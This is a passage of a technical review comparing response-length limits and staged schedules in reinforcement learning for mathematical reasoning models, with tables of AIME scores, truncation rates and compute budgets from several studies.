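*R-HORIZON* reports a three-stage run on ordinary mathematics problems in which raising the limit to 32k made responses considerably longer but hardly improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025. Accuracy did not improve much on pairs of linked problems either, in which the answer to one supplies a number needed for the next. These should benefit from more room because they take more work to solve. The 32k stage lasted only 280 steps, so it may have ended before slower gains appeared.

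Changing the problems had a clearer effect. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of 40k tokens, once on single problems and once on linked pairs. On paired AIME 2024 problems, the model trained on pairs scored 34.1%, compared with 16.7% for the model trained on single problems. It also scored higher on the ordinary AIME 2024 test, 65.4% compared with 57.9%, a difference of about two problems. On AIME 2025, the gain was under two points.

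A very high limit may also have little effect because few responses reach it. An and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a limit of up to 52k tokens, beyond the 32k window used in its pretraining. The truncation rate stayed below 10%, and they concluded that the model had too little practice at such lengths. When they sampled 1,920 responses to AIME problems from the finished model, only 26% of those longer than 32k tokens were correct.

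An and colleagues then applied YaRN, which rescales how a model encodes each token's position, without training the model further. Accuracy on responses longer than 32k rose to over 50%. Harder problems could still account for some of the errors on these responses, but at least part of the weakness seems to have come from how the model handled late positions. With YaRN, accuracy kept improving up to an evaluation limit of about 96k, rather than levelling off after 64k.

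An and colleagues also tried DeepScaleR's recipe on Qwen3 models, which were stronger to begin with, and saw only marginal gains or even declines. They warn that shortening a model's responses in the first stage is risky, and recommend starting at the maximum length the model's developers suggest when there is enough compute.

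## Staged training compared with training at full length

Three companies each trained a model twice from the same starting point, once with shorter length limits first and once at the final limit throughout. Skywork found no difference in accuracy, NVIDIA found that a short stage helped, and Zhipu AI found that short stages hurt. The final limit was 16k tokens in the first two comparisons and 64k in the third.

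### Comparisons with a final limit of 16k

He, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a length limit of 16k from the first step, then repeated the run with a limit of 8k until step 540 and 16k afterwards. The other settings were identical, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at about 60% in both runs. The staged run needed roughly 500 steps at 16k to catch up.

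Staging saved about 100 hours of training time over 1,000 steps. If every response had run to its limit, the staged run would have generated 27% fewer tokens. Its responses also stayed shorter for a while after the switch, which saved more. These savings are for an equal number of steps, and the saving in reaching a given accuracy may differ. If the 16k run reached 60% accuracy well before step 1,000, a developer could have stopped it early and avoided some of the extra hours.

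The comparison could also miss a small difference in accuracy because it used 8 samples per problem. NVIDIA estimated a sampling error of 1.8 points on the same test with 16 samples, which implies about 2.5 points with 8. A trend over many checkpoints is more reliable than any single score, but a lasting gap of two or three points would be hard to see.

NVIDIA's comparison in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* started from a 7-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses. One run began directly at 16k, while others spent between 1,200 and 2,300 steps at 8k first. The scores on AIME 2025, with 64 samples per problem and an evaluation limit of 32k, were:

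| Steps at 8k | Score before the 16k stage | Score after the 16k stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,200 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| 1,600 | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| 2,300 | 46.8% | 54.8% |

The 8k stage lowered the score at first, but the model then improved faster at 16k and levelled off 4.9 points higher than the run without that stage. This gap is far larger than the sampling error with 64 samples, although it amounts to only about one and a half problems.

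NVIDIA's explanation is that the 8k limit forces the model to reason more concisely. The responses of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, may be too long and complex for a much smaller model to imitate well. Once a model has learned to reason concisely, it can use the extra tokens at 16k for harder problems. The average training response did shorten, from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 by step 600, and stayed there. NVIDIA also suggests that the 8k stage eases the transition from imitating another model to learning from rewards.

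However, the runs differed in more than the length limit. The staged runs trained for at least 1,200 additional steps on relatively easy questions, most of which DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The 16k stage contained more hard questions, so the run that skipped the first stage also skipped the easy ones. Easy questions can help at the start of GRPO training because fewer groups fail completely.

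The extra steps alone are an unlikely cause, because the run without an 8k stage had already levelled off and the run with 2,300 steps at 8k did no better than the one with 1,200. The easy questions are harder to rule out, since NVIDIA did not train on them at 16k. Training on them at that length would show whether the length limit or the choice of questions was responsible.

Sampling temperature is another possible factor. In a separate test, NVIDIA's model scored 52.4% on AIME 2025 after the 16k stage when trained at a temperature of 0.6, and 56.8% when trained at 0.85. This 4.4-point difference is almost as large as the effect of the 8k stage. The two starting points may suit different temperatures, in which case tuning the temperature for each could have narrowed the gap.

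### A comparison with a final limit of 64k

Zhipu AI compared the two approaches in its technical report on GLM-4.5, also published in a bilingual edition as *GLM 4.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), using a smaller experimental model rather than GLM-4.5 itself. One run kept a 64k-token limit throughout, while the other raised its limit from 16k to 32k, 48k and then 64k. After about 2,000 steps, the run at 64k scored 83.4% on AIME 2024 and the staged run scored 80.6%, with 32 samples per problem.

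Before reinforcement learning, Zhipu fine-tuned the model on examples that taught it to write responses of up to 64k tokens. The company argues that the shorter limits made the model unlearn this. In the early stages, the model's average response became shorter and its accuracy dropped. The final stage at 64k did not fully reverse these changes, and Zhipu calls the drop irreversible.

A plausible explanation is that, under a 16k limit, the model never practises the later parts of a long response, and the reward favors responses that end sooner. When the limit rises, the model can learn only from the long responses it still writes. If these have become rare, it has few examples from which to recover the skill.

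The final gap of 2.8 points amounts to less than one AIME problem and could be partly due to chance, given NVIDIA's estimates of sampling error. The early drop in accuracy is stronger evidence because it is visible over a long stretch of training.

The training problems could also have contributed. Zhipu reports a run that switched to extremely hard problems partway through, with 512 responses sampled for each, and also ended at 83.4% after about 2,000 steps. A run that stayed with moderately hard problems ended at 81.8%. Because the 83.4% scores match, the run with harder problems may be the single-stage run in the length comparison. If so, and if the staged run did not get the harder problems, they could account for more than half of the 2.8 points. The report does not specify which problems the staged run used.

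### One moderate limit for a long run

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, asked whether small models need elaborate training schedules. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics with the same fixed settings, including a 16k window that left 15k tokens for the response. They used ordinary GRPO with a looser upper clipping bound. They did not use a KL penalty, a length penalty or filtering of problems by difficulty.

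The first model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was also DeepScaleR's starting point. The table compares the result with two models that other teams trained in stages from the same starting point. The average covers nine mathematics tests, and the evaluation limit was 32k.

| Model | Length limits | Steps | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | none | 29.9% | 37.7% |
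| DeepScaleR | 8k, 16k, 24k | 1,750 | 40.2% | 44.9% |
| ProRL-V2 | 8k, 16k, 8k | about 3,450 | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| JustRL | 16k | 4,380 | 52.6% | 54.9% |

Most of JustRL's lead over DeepScaleR probably comes from more training. JustRL's run used 32 GPUs for about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours, three times as many as DeepScaleR's. The difference in tokens is larger. He, Qu and colleagues estimate each run's token budget by multiplying steps, problems per step, rollouts per problem and the length limit. They give 2.2 billion tokens for DeepScaleR, but the numbers they list for that run multiply to about 22 billion, so the published figure seems to be a mistake. JustRL's budget is about 140 billion tokens, or 6.5 times the corrected figure.

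ProRL-V2 is a fairer comparison because its budget was at least as large as JustRL's. It trained in nine stages, with scheduled length penalties and resets of the reference model. *JustRL* estimates that ProRL-V2's budget was twice JustRL's, assuming that ProRL-V2 discarded half of its rollouts as uninformative. Without that assumption, the two budgets are about equal. JustRL's average was 1.8 points higher, which suggests that the stages are unnecessary at this model size. This does not show that the stages were harmful, because the two recipes also differed in data and many other settings.

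The same settings worked on a stronger model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, whose average rose from 56.7% to 64.3% in 3,440 steps. QuestA, which other researchers trained from the same model with a 32k limit and partial solutions as hints, averaged 63.8%. A 16k limit was therefore enough to match a recipe with a 32k limit, at least on these tests.

JustRL is also relevant to NVIDIA's explanation because its first model learned a more compact style without an 8k stage. The model's training responses averaged 7,000 to 8,000 tokens at the start and shortened to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000. The 16k limit still put some pressure on length, but the average response was only about half that long when training began.

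He, Qu and colleagues increased the pressure toward short responses by adding DAPO's soft penalty over the last 4k tokens before the limit. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at about 50%, compared with 55% without the penalty, and entropy fell from between 1.2 and 1.4 to between 0.5 and 0.6. They believe the penalty made the model settle on short responses before it had explored what worked. This is a single run on a small model, but it shows one way a first stage with a tight length limit could also reduce accuracy.

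The team did not have the compute for a controlled test of staging. Such a test would need a run with JustRL's settings and an 8k first stage.

### Whether training needs long rollouts at all

In October 2026, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* examined whether reinforcement learning needs long rollout windows. Its method puts several problems into one prompt, gives partial credit, and keeps the length limit short throughout training. The researchers trained 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on three problems at a time, under a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. They compared the resources this required with those for ordinary GRPO on one problem at a time with a 32k-token limit.

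| Model | Tokens per step, one problem at 32k | Tokens per step, three problems at 8k | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 975,464 | 174,957 | 82.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 793,832 | 165,788 | 79.1% |

Partial credit helps because a group of responses is informative whenever the number of correct answers varies. If a response contains *c* correct answers with probability *p*_c, and the *G* responses in a group are independent, the chance of an informative group is

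$$1-\sum_{c=0}^{N} p_c^{\,G}$$

where *N* is the number of problems in the prompt. Suppose nine responses in ten finish no correct answer before the limit and one in ten finishes one. A group of eight then has a 57% chance of being informative, even if every response is cut off before the third problem. The method still fails if the limit is too short for even the first answer.

Under this limit, the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy reward rose from 0.14 in the first 50 of 1,000 steps to 0.51 in the last 50, and its average response to three problems shortened from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens. On nine tests with one problem per prompt, its average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7%, and the smaller model's rose from 75.3% to 77.7%. Both models also used about 20% to 25% fewer tokens during testing.

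These scores compare each trained model with its starting point. The paper gives no accuracy for the models trained at 32k, so it does not show whether the short limit reduced accuracy. The gains are small and uneven. On AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, while the larger one fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. Every AIME score in the paper is a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests that each problem was attempted only once and that the scores are very noisy.

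The comparison shows that a step can take much less compute, but not how many steps each method needs to reach the same accuracy, which the researchers acknowledge is a separate measurement.

### What open laboratories do now

Some recent reports from open laboratories describe high length limits that change little or not at all during training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the American company Zyphra, gives a limit of 81,920 tokens for nearly all of the model's reinforcement learning. The limit was 65k only in the first half of a 232-step warm-up on mathematics and puzzles. The median response in the warm-up was about 17.6k tokens, and nine in ten responses were shorter than about 30k. The 65k limit therefore cut off few responses and put little pressure on the model to be brief.

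ZAYA1's training still has stages, but they differ mainly in the kind of problem. After the warm-up, the model trained for 400 steps on automatically generated puzzles with adaptive difficulty. Responses in this stage ran to around 50k tokens, and steps took about twice as long on average as in the later mathematics and code stage. The developers accepted the slower steps instead of lowering the length limit.

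Zhipu seems to have kept to its conclusion from GLM-4.5. *GLM-5* (2026) describes fine-tuning on sequences of up to 202,752 tokens, followed by reinforcement learning on a balanced mixture of mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. It describes the algorithm, group size and choice of problems for the reinforcement learning, but mentions no schedule of length limits. It doesn't state the limit either, so it is weaker evidence of current practice than the ZAYA1 report.

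NVIDIA has continued to use stages for some tasks. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), it trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models to follow instructions with a limit of 8k tokens and then 16k. A third model can answer with or without a chain of thought. NVIDIA trained it to follow instructions without one and kept the limit at 8k in both stages. For training on human preferences, all three models had a single limit of 12k.

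### Why the results differ

The three controlled comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| | Skywork | NVIDIA | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 7 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Size not given, trained to write up to 64k tokens |
| Staged limits | 8k, 16k | 8k, 16k | 16k, 32k, 48k, 64k |
| Single limit | 16k | 16k | 64k |
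| Truncation rate at the start of the first stage | About 40% | About 30% | Not given |
| Training steps | Equal | At least 1,200 more with staging | About equal |
| Effect of staging on AIME | None visible | +4.9 points | −2.8 points |

The most important difference may be the length limit in the single-stage runs. Skywork's starting model averaged about 12.5k tokens per response on AIME 2024, so even a 16k limit would have cut off a substantial share of its attempts at such problems. If a tight limit damages long reasoning, it probably did so to some extent in both of Skywork's runs, and comparing them would not reveal the damage. Zhipu's single-stage run allowed responses as long as its model had been trained to produce. Skywork's and NVIDIA's results therefore support starting at 8k rather than 16k, but neither company compared the 8k start with a run at 32k or 64k throughout.

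The starting model probably matters too, perhaps less because of how long its responses are than because of how much the length improves its accuracy. Skywork's model kept its accuracy when the 8k stage cut the length of its responses by more than half, so much of what it had been writing was unnecessary. Zhipu's model, which was much stronger, lost accuracy as its responses got shorter. It ended above 80% on the test where Skywork's runs levelled off at 60%. The problems that a strong model still gets wrong tend to be hard, and hard problems are more likely to require long solutions.

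Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement. An and colleagues saw marginal gains or declines when they applied DeepScaleR's schedule to Qwen3 models, including one with 4 billion parameters. That model is smaller than the ones Skywork and NVIDIA successfully trained with stages, but it started as a stronger reasoner. JustRL shows that a single limit can also work at 1.5 billion parameters, the size at which DeepScaleR made staging popular. Size may still have some effect, since nobody has published a comparison that varies only size.

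The effect of training length is harder to assess. Skywork's staged run caught up after about 500 steps at its final limit. Zhipu ran four stages in about 2,000 steps, or about 500 each if they were equally long. Its model had further to recover than Skywork's, from 16k to 64k, and might have needed more steps at its final limit. Zhipu's description of the drop as irreversible applies only to the training it ran. JustRL's model was still improving after thousands of steps, so a comparison that ends at 1,000 or 2,000 may not show which schedule produces the better model in a longer run.

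Skywork and Zhipu both compared their runs at roughly equal numbers of steps, so counting steps instead of compute cannot by itself explain why they disagree. But it does affect what a developer should conclude from Zhipu's result. If the four stages were equally long, the staged run's limit averaged 40k, and the maximum number of tokens it could generate was five eighths of the single-stage run's maximum. With the same token budget, the staged run could have continued for another 750 steps at 64k. It is unknown whether those steps would have made up the 2.8 points.

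The evidence rules out model size as the only cause of the conflict between Skywork and Zhipu, and makes the counting of steps an unlikely cause. The starting model's strength, its response length and the choice of limits all changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. A team could separate them by training both Skywork's and Zhipu's starting models with an 8k start, a 16k start and a constant 64k limit, using the same compute for every run.

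## What a model trained under a limit does with more room

A staged schedule works only if a model trained under a short limit can still learn to use a longer one. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small models under fixed limits, then tested them with far more tokens, without first training them under a longer limit. Accuracy rose sharply near the training limit *T*, but with enough room the trained models did far worse than the models they started from.

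### Accuracy at the limit and beyond it

The researchers trained the three models, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, with GRPO on DeepScaleR's mathematics problems. Training ran for at most 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Truncated responses earned zero reward, and there was no KL penalty. The training limits were 4k and 8k for Qwen and 1k and 2k for the other two, deliberately shorter than the models' usual responses to AIME problems. The table shows AIME scores and average response lengths before and after training. The highest evaluation limit was 64k for Qwen and 16k for the others.

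| Model and *T* | Score at *T* | Score at the highest limit | Average response at the highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4k | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.1% | 27.3k → 5.0k |
| Qwen, 8k | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27.3k → 6.2k |
| Gemma, 1k | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6.9k → 1.1k |
| Gemma, 2k | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6.9k → 1.9k |
| Nemotron, 1k | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6.1k → 1.0k |
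| Nemotron, 2k | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6.1k → 2.0k |

Qwen trained at 4k gained 34.8 points at an evaluation limit of 4k and lost 30.2 points at 64k. In all six cases, the trained model still scored higher than its starting point at twice *T* but lower at eight times *T*. A developer who tested only near the training limit would see a large improvement but not the loss at longer limits.

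The trained models benefited from a little extra room. Qwen trained at 4k improved from 35.9% at 4k to 47.6% at 16k, because some of its responses ran past the training limit. From 16k to 64k it gained only 0.6 points, while the starting model's score doubled from 38.9% to 78.3%.

These results are unlikely to be due to chance. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds at each limit, and all 18 runs showed the same reversal. The three Qwen runs trained at 4k scored between 46.1% and 51.7% at the highest limit. The reversal also appeared in the final checkpoints, so it did not depend on choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score at *T*.

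The effect does not depend on training with mathematics problems either. The researchers trained each model once on 15,000 problems from 104 automatic generators, with *T* at 4k for Qwen and 2k for the others. On AIME, Qwen gained 31.1 points at 4k and lost 25.0 at 64k. Gemma gained 21.7 at 2k and lost 15.0 at 16k. Nemotron gained only 0.6 at 2k and still lost 10.6 at 16k, so training can make a model worse at longer limits even when it barely helps at *T*.

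### Smaller losses on science and code

The mathematics training also shortened responses to GPQA's science questions and LiveCodeBench's programming problems, but it cost less accuracy there. Qwen's scores at an evaluation limit of 64k were:

| Test | Starting model | *T* = 4k | *T* = 8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| GPQA | 78.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 44.4% | 35.4% | 43.4% |

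After training at 8k, the average response fell from 11.2k to 4.6k tokens on GPQA and from 38.3k to 8.3k on LiveCodeBench. Many users would accept a loss of one or two points for reductions that large. After training at 2k, Nemotron even improved on GPQA at 64k, from 51.5% to 55.6%.

On GPQA, the starting model scored 60.3% when forced to answer at 4k tokens, and the 4k-trained model scored 67.2% at the same limit. Most of the apparent gain from training therefore came from finishing in time. On AIME, the starting model scored only 9.4% when forced to answer, compared with 35.9% after training, so the model must also have learned to fit more useful reasoning into 4k tokens.

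The small loss on LiveCodeBench is harder to interpret. Even at 64k, the limit cut off 45% of the starting model's responses, so its score might have risen further with more room. On GPQA, almost every response finished within 32k, so that comparison is more reliable.

### Forcing the trained model to continue

If training had only taught the model to stop early, making it continue might restore its accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues made the 4k-trained Qwen model continue up to four times by removing its final answer and the marker that ended its reasoning, then adding the word "Wait".

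With 64k tokens allowed, accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench. At an evaluation limit of 4k tokens, forcing the model to continue lowered its AIME score by 36.1 points because this discarded answers the model had already finished within the limit.

The researchers conclude that training compressed the reasoning itself and did not merely teach the model to stop. However, the four continuations added only about 2.6k tokens on AIME, and the total was still far below the starting model's average of 27.3k. Adding "Wait" was therefore not enough to make the model reason for that long, and the experiment does not show what would happen if it did.

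Stating the budget in the prompt did not help much either. The starting model still averaged 23.4k tokens when the prompt gave it a budget of 4k. The researchers then trained one model with both the stated budget and the actual limit set to 4k, and another with both set to 16k. When tested with no stated budget and 64k tokens allowed, the two models scored 52.2% and 65.0% on AIME, compared with 76.1% for the starting model in the same experiment. The shortening therefore persisted without a budget in the prompt.

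The 16k result also suggests that the problem extends beyond very tight limits. A higher *T* reduced the loss, but even at 16k it was about 11 points, and the average response was only 10.6k tokens.

### Changing the data, the reward and the training method

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the 8k Qwen run with one change at a time. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The table gives AIME scores at four evaluation limits, with 16 samples per problem.

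| Training | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems | 43.3% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Masking truncated responses | 38.3% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Soft length penalty | 44.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced answers | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
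| Dr. GRPO | 48.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 47.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Strong KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Supervised, naturally short responses | 7.8% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Supervised, artificially cut responses | 18.5% | 26.1% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

Each variant had one training seed, and the margin of error is about ten points, so small differences, such as the one between standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO, are weak evidence that one variant is better. The scores above 70% at 64k differ more clearly from the rest.

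The easier problems were grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The starting model's median response to them was about 3.7k tokens, and an 8k limit cut off 24% of responses. The median was 19k on DeepScaleR's problems and 61k on the harder set, from NVIDIA, and the limit cut off 79% and 99% of responses, respectively. Training on GSM8K preserved most of the accuracy at 64k but gave a much smaller gain at 8k. Truncation is a plausible reason, though the model also had less to learn from problems it could usually solve.

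Masking truncated responses removes the penalty for running over the limit, but it did not prevent the loss. A response over the limit still never earns a reward, so the model learns only from successes that fit within it. This is consistent with the results of Mu and colleagues, who trained a model only on its successes at 8k and found a six-point loss at 32k.

In this study, the soft penalty began 512 tokens before the limit. It gave the lowest scores of any reinforcement learning variant at 32k and 64k tokens, although its gap from standard GRPO could be noise. Forced answers, by contrast, left the model almost unchanged, because a response that exceeded the limit could still earn the reward.

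Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of by response length. This change made no clear difference at any limit, so dividing by response length is not the main cause of the problem here.

The strong KL penalty may be the most useful compromise. The model trained with it scored 18 points lower than the standard GRPO model at 8k, about the same at 16k, and 13 points higher at 32k. It also beat the starting model at every limit up to 32k. The weak penalty had almost no effect.

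The two supervised runs show that the effect does not require reinforcement learning. In both, the model learned from its own correct responses of at most about 4k tokens. In one run, these responses had ended on their own. In the other, the researchers had cut off longer responses at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept the responses whose answer was correct. Training on the natural responses slightly raised the score at 64k tokens, while training on the cut ones nearly halved it.

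In a cut response, the reasoning stops partway through an argument and an answer follows anyway. A model that imitates this may learn to do the same on problems where it rarely works. The two sets probably also differed in their problems, since responses that end naturally within 4k tend to come from easier ones. But the responses in both sets were short, so short examples alone cannot explain the damage.

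### Why the gain and the loss came together

In principle, a model could keep both benefits by answering half the AIME problems within 8k tokens and continuing to work on the rest, for a score of about 50% at 8k and close to 80% at 64k. No variant achieved this, because the reward doesn't encourage continuing on the harder half. When *T* is 8k, a correct answer at 20k tokens gets no reward, while a hasty answer at 7k is usually wrong but sometimes gets the full reward. Training therefore favours the hasty answer even when further reasoning would have solved the problem.

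The pressure to finish sooner also produces most of the gain at the training limit. Before training, only 5% of Qwen's AIME responses finished within 8k, so its score at that limit could not rise much until it learned to finish sooner. Easier problems, forced answers and a strong KL penalty all weakened that pressure, so they preserved more accuracy at 64k but gave up some or all of the gain at 8k.

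The model also has no reliable way to determine its token limit. The prompt is the same whether the limit is 8k or 64k, and each model trained with a stated budget was trained with only one. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training across several limits, telling the model how many tokens are available, or keeping long successful responses in the training data, but they leave all three for future work.

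### Training that leaves room for further attempts

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, studied how to train a model that keeps improving beyond *T*, which they call extrapolation. They first tested ten open models on AIME 2025, and nearly all improved little between 16k and 32k tokens. The ten included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had only supervised training, and models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence that a length limit caused it. The budget internalization result is stronger because it includes a comparison with the starting model.

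Their explanation for successful extrapolation is that a model uses extra tokens to make further attempts and check them. Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and the model always recognizes a correct answer. The chance of still having no answer after *k* attempts is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = p^k$$

If each attempt independently fails with probability *p* = 0.9, the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, and at least once in twenty attempts 88% of the time. Training can improve these odds by making each attempt better, which lowers *p*, or by teaching the model to make more attempts, which raises *k*. A short limit leaves room only for making each attempt better.

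A model trained under a limit benefits from more room only if checking an answer is easier for it than finding one. In Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained at about 1k tokens or less kept improving at evaluation limits 8 to 16 times as high. In multiplication, where the model was poor at checking its work, 16 times as many tokens added at most two points. After the model was taught to check intermediate steps before reinforcement learning, extra tokens helped there too.

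Penalties for wrong answers can lengthen reasoning. When a wrong response ends by itself, the penalty makes every token in it less likely, including the end token, so the model may later write "Wait" and try again instead of stopping. Setlur and colleagues found that removing these penalties made responses shorter, less varied and more repetitive at high evaluation limits.

A tight limit can reverse this effect. A truncated response has no ending for the penalty to discourage, so the penalty discourages the long reasoning instead. Penalties therefore encourage the model to keep going when most failed responses end on their own, and to stop sooner when most are truncated. This would explain why training with an 8k-token limit can lengthen one model's responses and shorten another's.

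To choose a limit, the team divided DeepScaleR's problems into easy, medium and hard thirds by how often a stronger model solved them. They trained on the easy third with *T* at 4k, 8k or 16k. The 4k model scored best when the test also allowed 4k, but it did not improve when the test limit rose from 8k to 32k. The 16k model scored lower than the 8k model when tested at 16k, which the researchers attribute to noisier updates from long rollouts. Training at 8k gave the best results when the test allowed more room.

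Problem difficulty also mattered. Among models trained at 8k, the one that saw only easy problems did best on AIME 2025 at 32k, even though AIME problems are hard. Adding medium and hard problems improved results at 8k on a mixture like the training set, from 54.3% to 58.9%. Zavidnyi and colleagues later found the same trade-off with GSM8K.

The *e3* recipe therefore raises the limit and the difficulty together. It trains Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems at 8k, then on medium and hard problems at 16k. For each stage, a rule of thumb gives the smallest limit *B* at which doubling the room would add little:

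$$J(2B) \le \kappa\,J(B), \qquad B \ge B_0$$

Here *J*(*B*) is the current model's accuracy on that stage's problems with *B* tokens, and *B*₀ is a reasonable minimum, such as the model's average response length. The team used κ = 1.2, so doubling the limit must not raise accuracy by more than a fifth. For the final stage, they judged either 16k or 24k safe and chose 16k because of GPU memory.

The finished model scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, up from 35.5%, and kept improving up to 32k tokens, twice its highest training limit. In a separate test on Countdown, raising the difficulty and the limit together worked better than raising the limit alone. These results show that a short first stage does not always prevent a model from using more tokens. But they cover only one small model on mathematics and a doubling of the limit. The largest losses in the budget internalization study appeared at eight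 to sixteen times *T*.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) also treats poor extrapolation as a basic limitation of reinforcement learning on long responses. It reports that one earlier approach extended useful reasoning to about three or four times the training limit, beyond which performance usually levelled off. DeepCoder's gain from 32k to 64k is within that range.

### The same three limits on a robot model

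In *Athena-Brain Technical Report*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also compared limits of 4k, 8k and 16k. Their 8-billion-parameter model is meant to run on a robot, where long responses cause delays. They trained it on a small mixture of tasks under each limit and compared the results after 40 steps, when the rewards had nearly levelled off.

The 4k limit substantially hurt performance on complex reasoning tasks. Results improved as the limit rose to 16k, while responses became only moderately longer. If this comparison used the report's standard test limit of 40,960 tokens, truncation during testing probably didn't cause the 4k model's weak results.

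The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the limit, because a separate reward also favoured shorter correct answers. Responses became shorter under all three limits. Li and colleagues did not test limits above 16k tokens, arguing that too much room would weaken the reward for shorter answers. The results appear only in a graph, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The best training limit here was 16k, whereas in *e3* it was 8k. One likely reason is that *e3*'s comparison used only easy problems, which need fewer tokens. Both teams found a 4k training limit too short for a model that should reason well when given more tokens.

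### Why Skywork's model kept its accuracy

In Skywork's 8k stage, its 7-billion-parameter model shortened its responses by more than half and still scored about the same at 32k. This seems to contradict the budget internalization study, but the two starting models depended on long reasoning to very different degrees. Mu and colleagues measured the AIME accuracies below for Skywork's starting model on the 2024 test.

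| | Skywork's first stage | Qwen3.5-4B trained at 8k |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation rate at the start of training | About 40% | About 79% |
| Average AIME response before training | 12.5k | 27.3k |
| AIME accuracy before training, 8k allowed | 39.3% | 7.8% |
| AIME accuracy before training, 32k allowed | 55.3% | 65.6% |
| Change at 32k after training | About none | −11.9 points |
| Length of training | 740 steps | At most 300 steps |

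Skywork's starting model already needed no more than 8k tokens for most of the problems it could solve. Qwen3.5-4B needed more than that for most of the problems it could solve, so pressure to finish within 8k put far more of its accuracy at risk. Qwen's loss was already nearly 12 points at 32k, so testing it at 64k does not fully explain the gap between the two models.

The rule from *e3* supports the same conclusion. On AIME, doubling the limit from 8k to 16k multiplied Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by five, and the gain from doubling fell to a factor of 1.2 only at a limit of about 32k. For Skywork's starting model, accuracy rose by an average factor of 1.19 per doubling between 8k and 32k. AIME problems are harder than most training problems, so the rule might allow a shorter limit in practice, but 8k was clearly much tighter for Qwen than for Skywork's starting model.

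Short training may also have contributed to the loss. NVIDIA's first AceReason model needed 1,000 to 2,000 steps at 8k to recover from its initial drop in accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped by step 300, when some recovery might still have been possible. Stopping early is unlikely to account for the whole loss, because training at 8k never rewards a solution that needs more than 8k tokens.

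### Whether raising the limit repairs the loss

The study by Zavidnyi and colleagues shows the damage a short first stage can do to a model. Every training run in the paper and its appendices kept *T* fixed, so they did not test how much of the lost accuracy a full staged schedule, with later stages at higher limits, would restore.

Recovery could be slow if few long responses remain to learn from, as may have happened with Zhipu's model. By the end of the 8k Qwen runs, the average response was about 6k tokens, and going from 16k to 64k did not improve accuracy. Penalizing wrong answers that end early could gradually encourage longer reasoning, as in *e3*, but how quickly is unknown.

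Skywork's model started writing longer and more accurate responses as soon as its limit rose to 16k, so a model can lengthen its reasoning again after a stage with a short limit. But Skywork's model had not lost accuracy at 32k. Zhipu's comparison for GLM-4.5 used a model that a short limit could hurt more, and the staged run still finished 2.8 points behind. Models therefore seem able to recover to some extent, but nobody has shown this for a loss as large as Qwen3.5-4B's. The trained checkpoints are public, so other researchers can continue training them at 32k or 64k and measure any recovery.

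## Schedules that lower the limit or alternate it

Rising schedules save compute by keeping responses short at first, then allow longer ones. A developer who wants the finished model to answer briefly has reason to lower the limit during training instead. Other schedules alternate between tightening the limit to remove padding and loosening it to let the model explore.

### Lowering the limit in rounds

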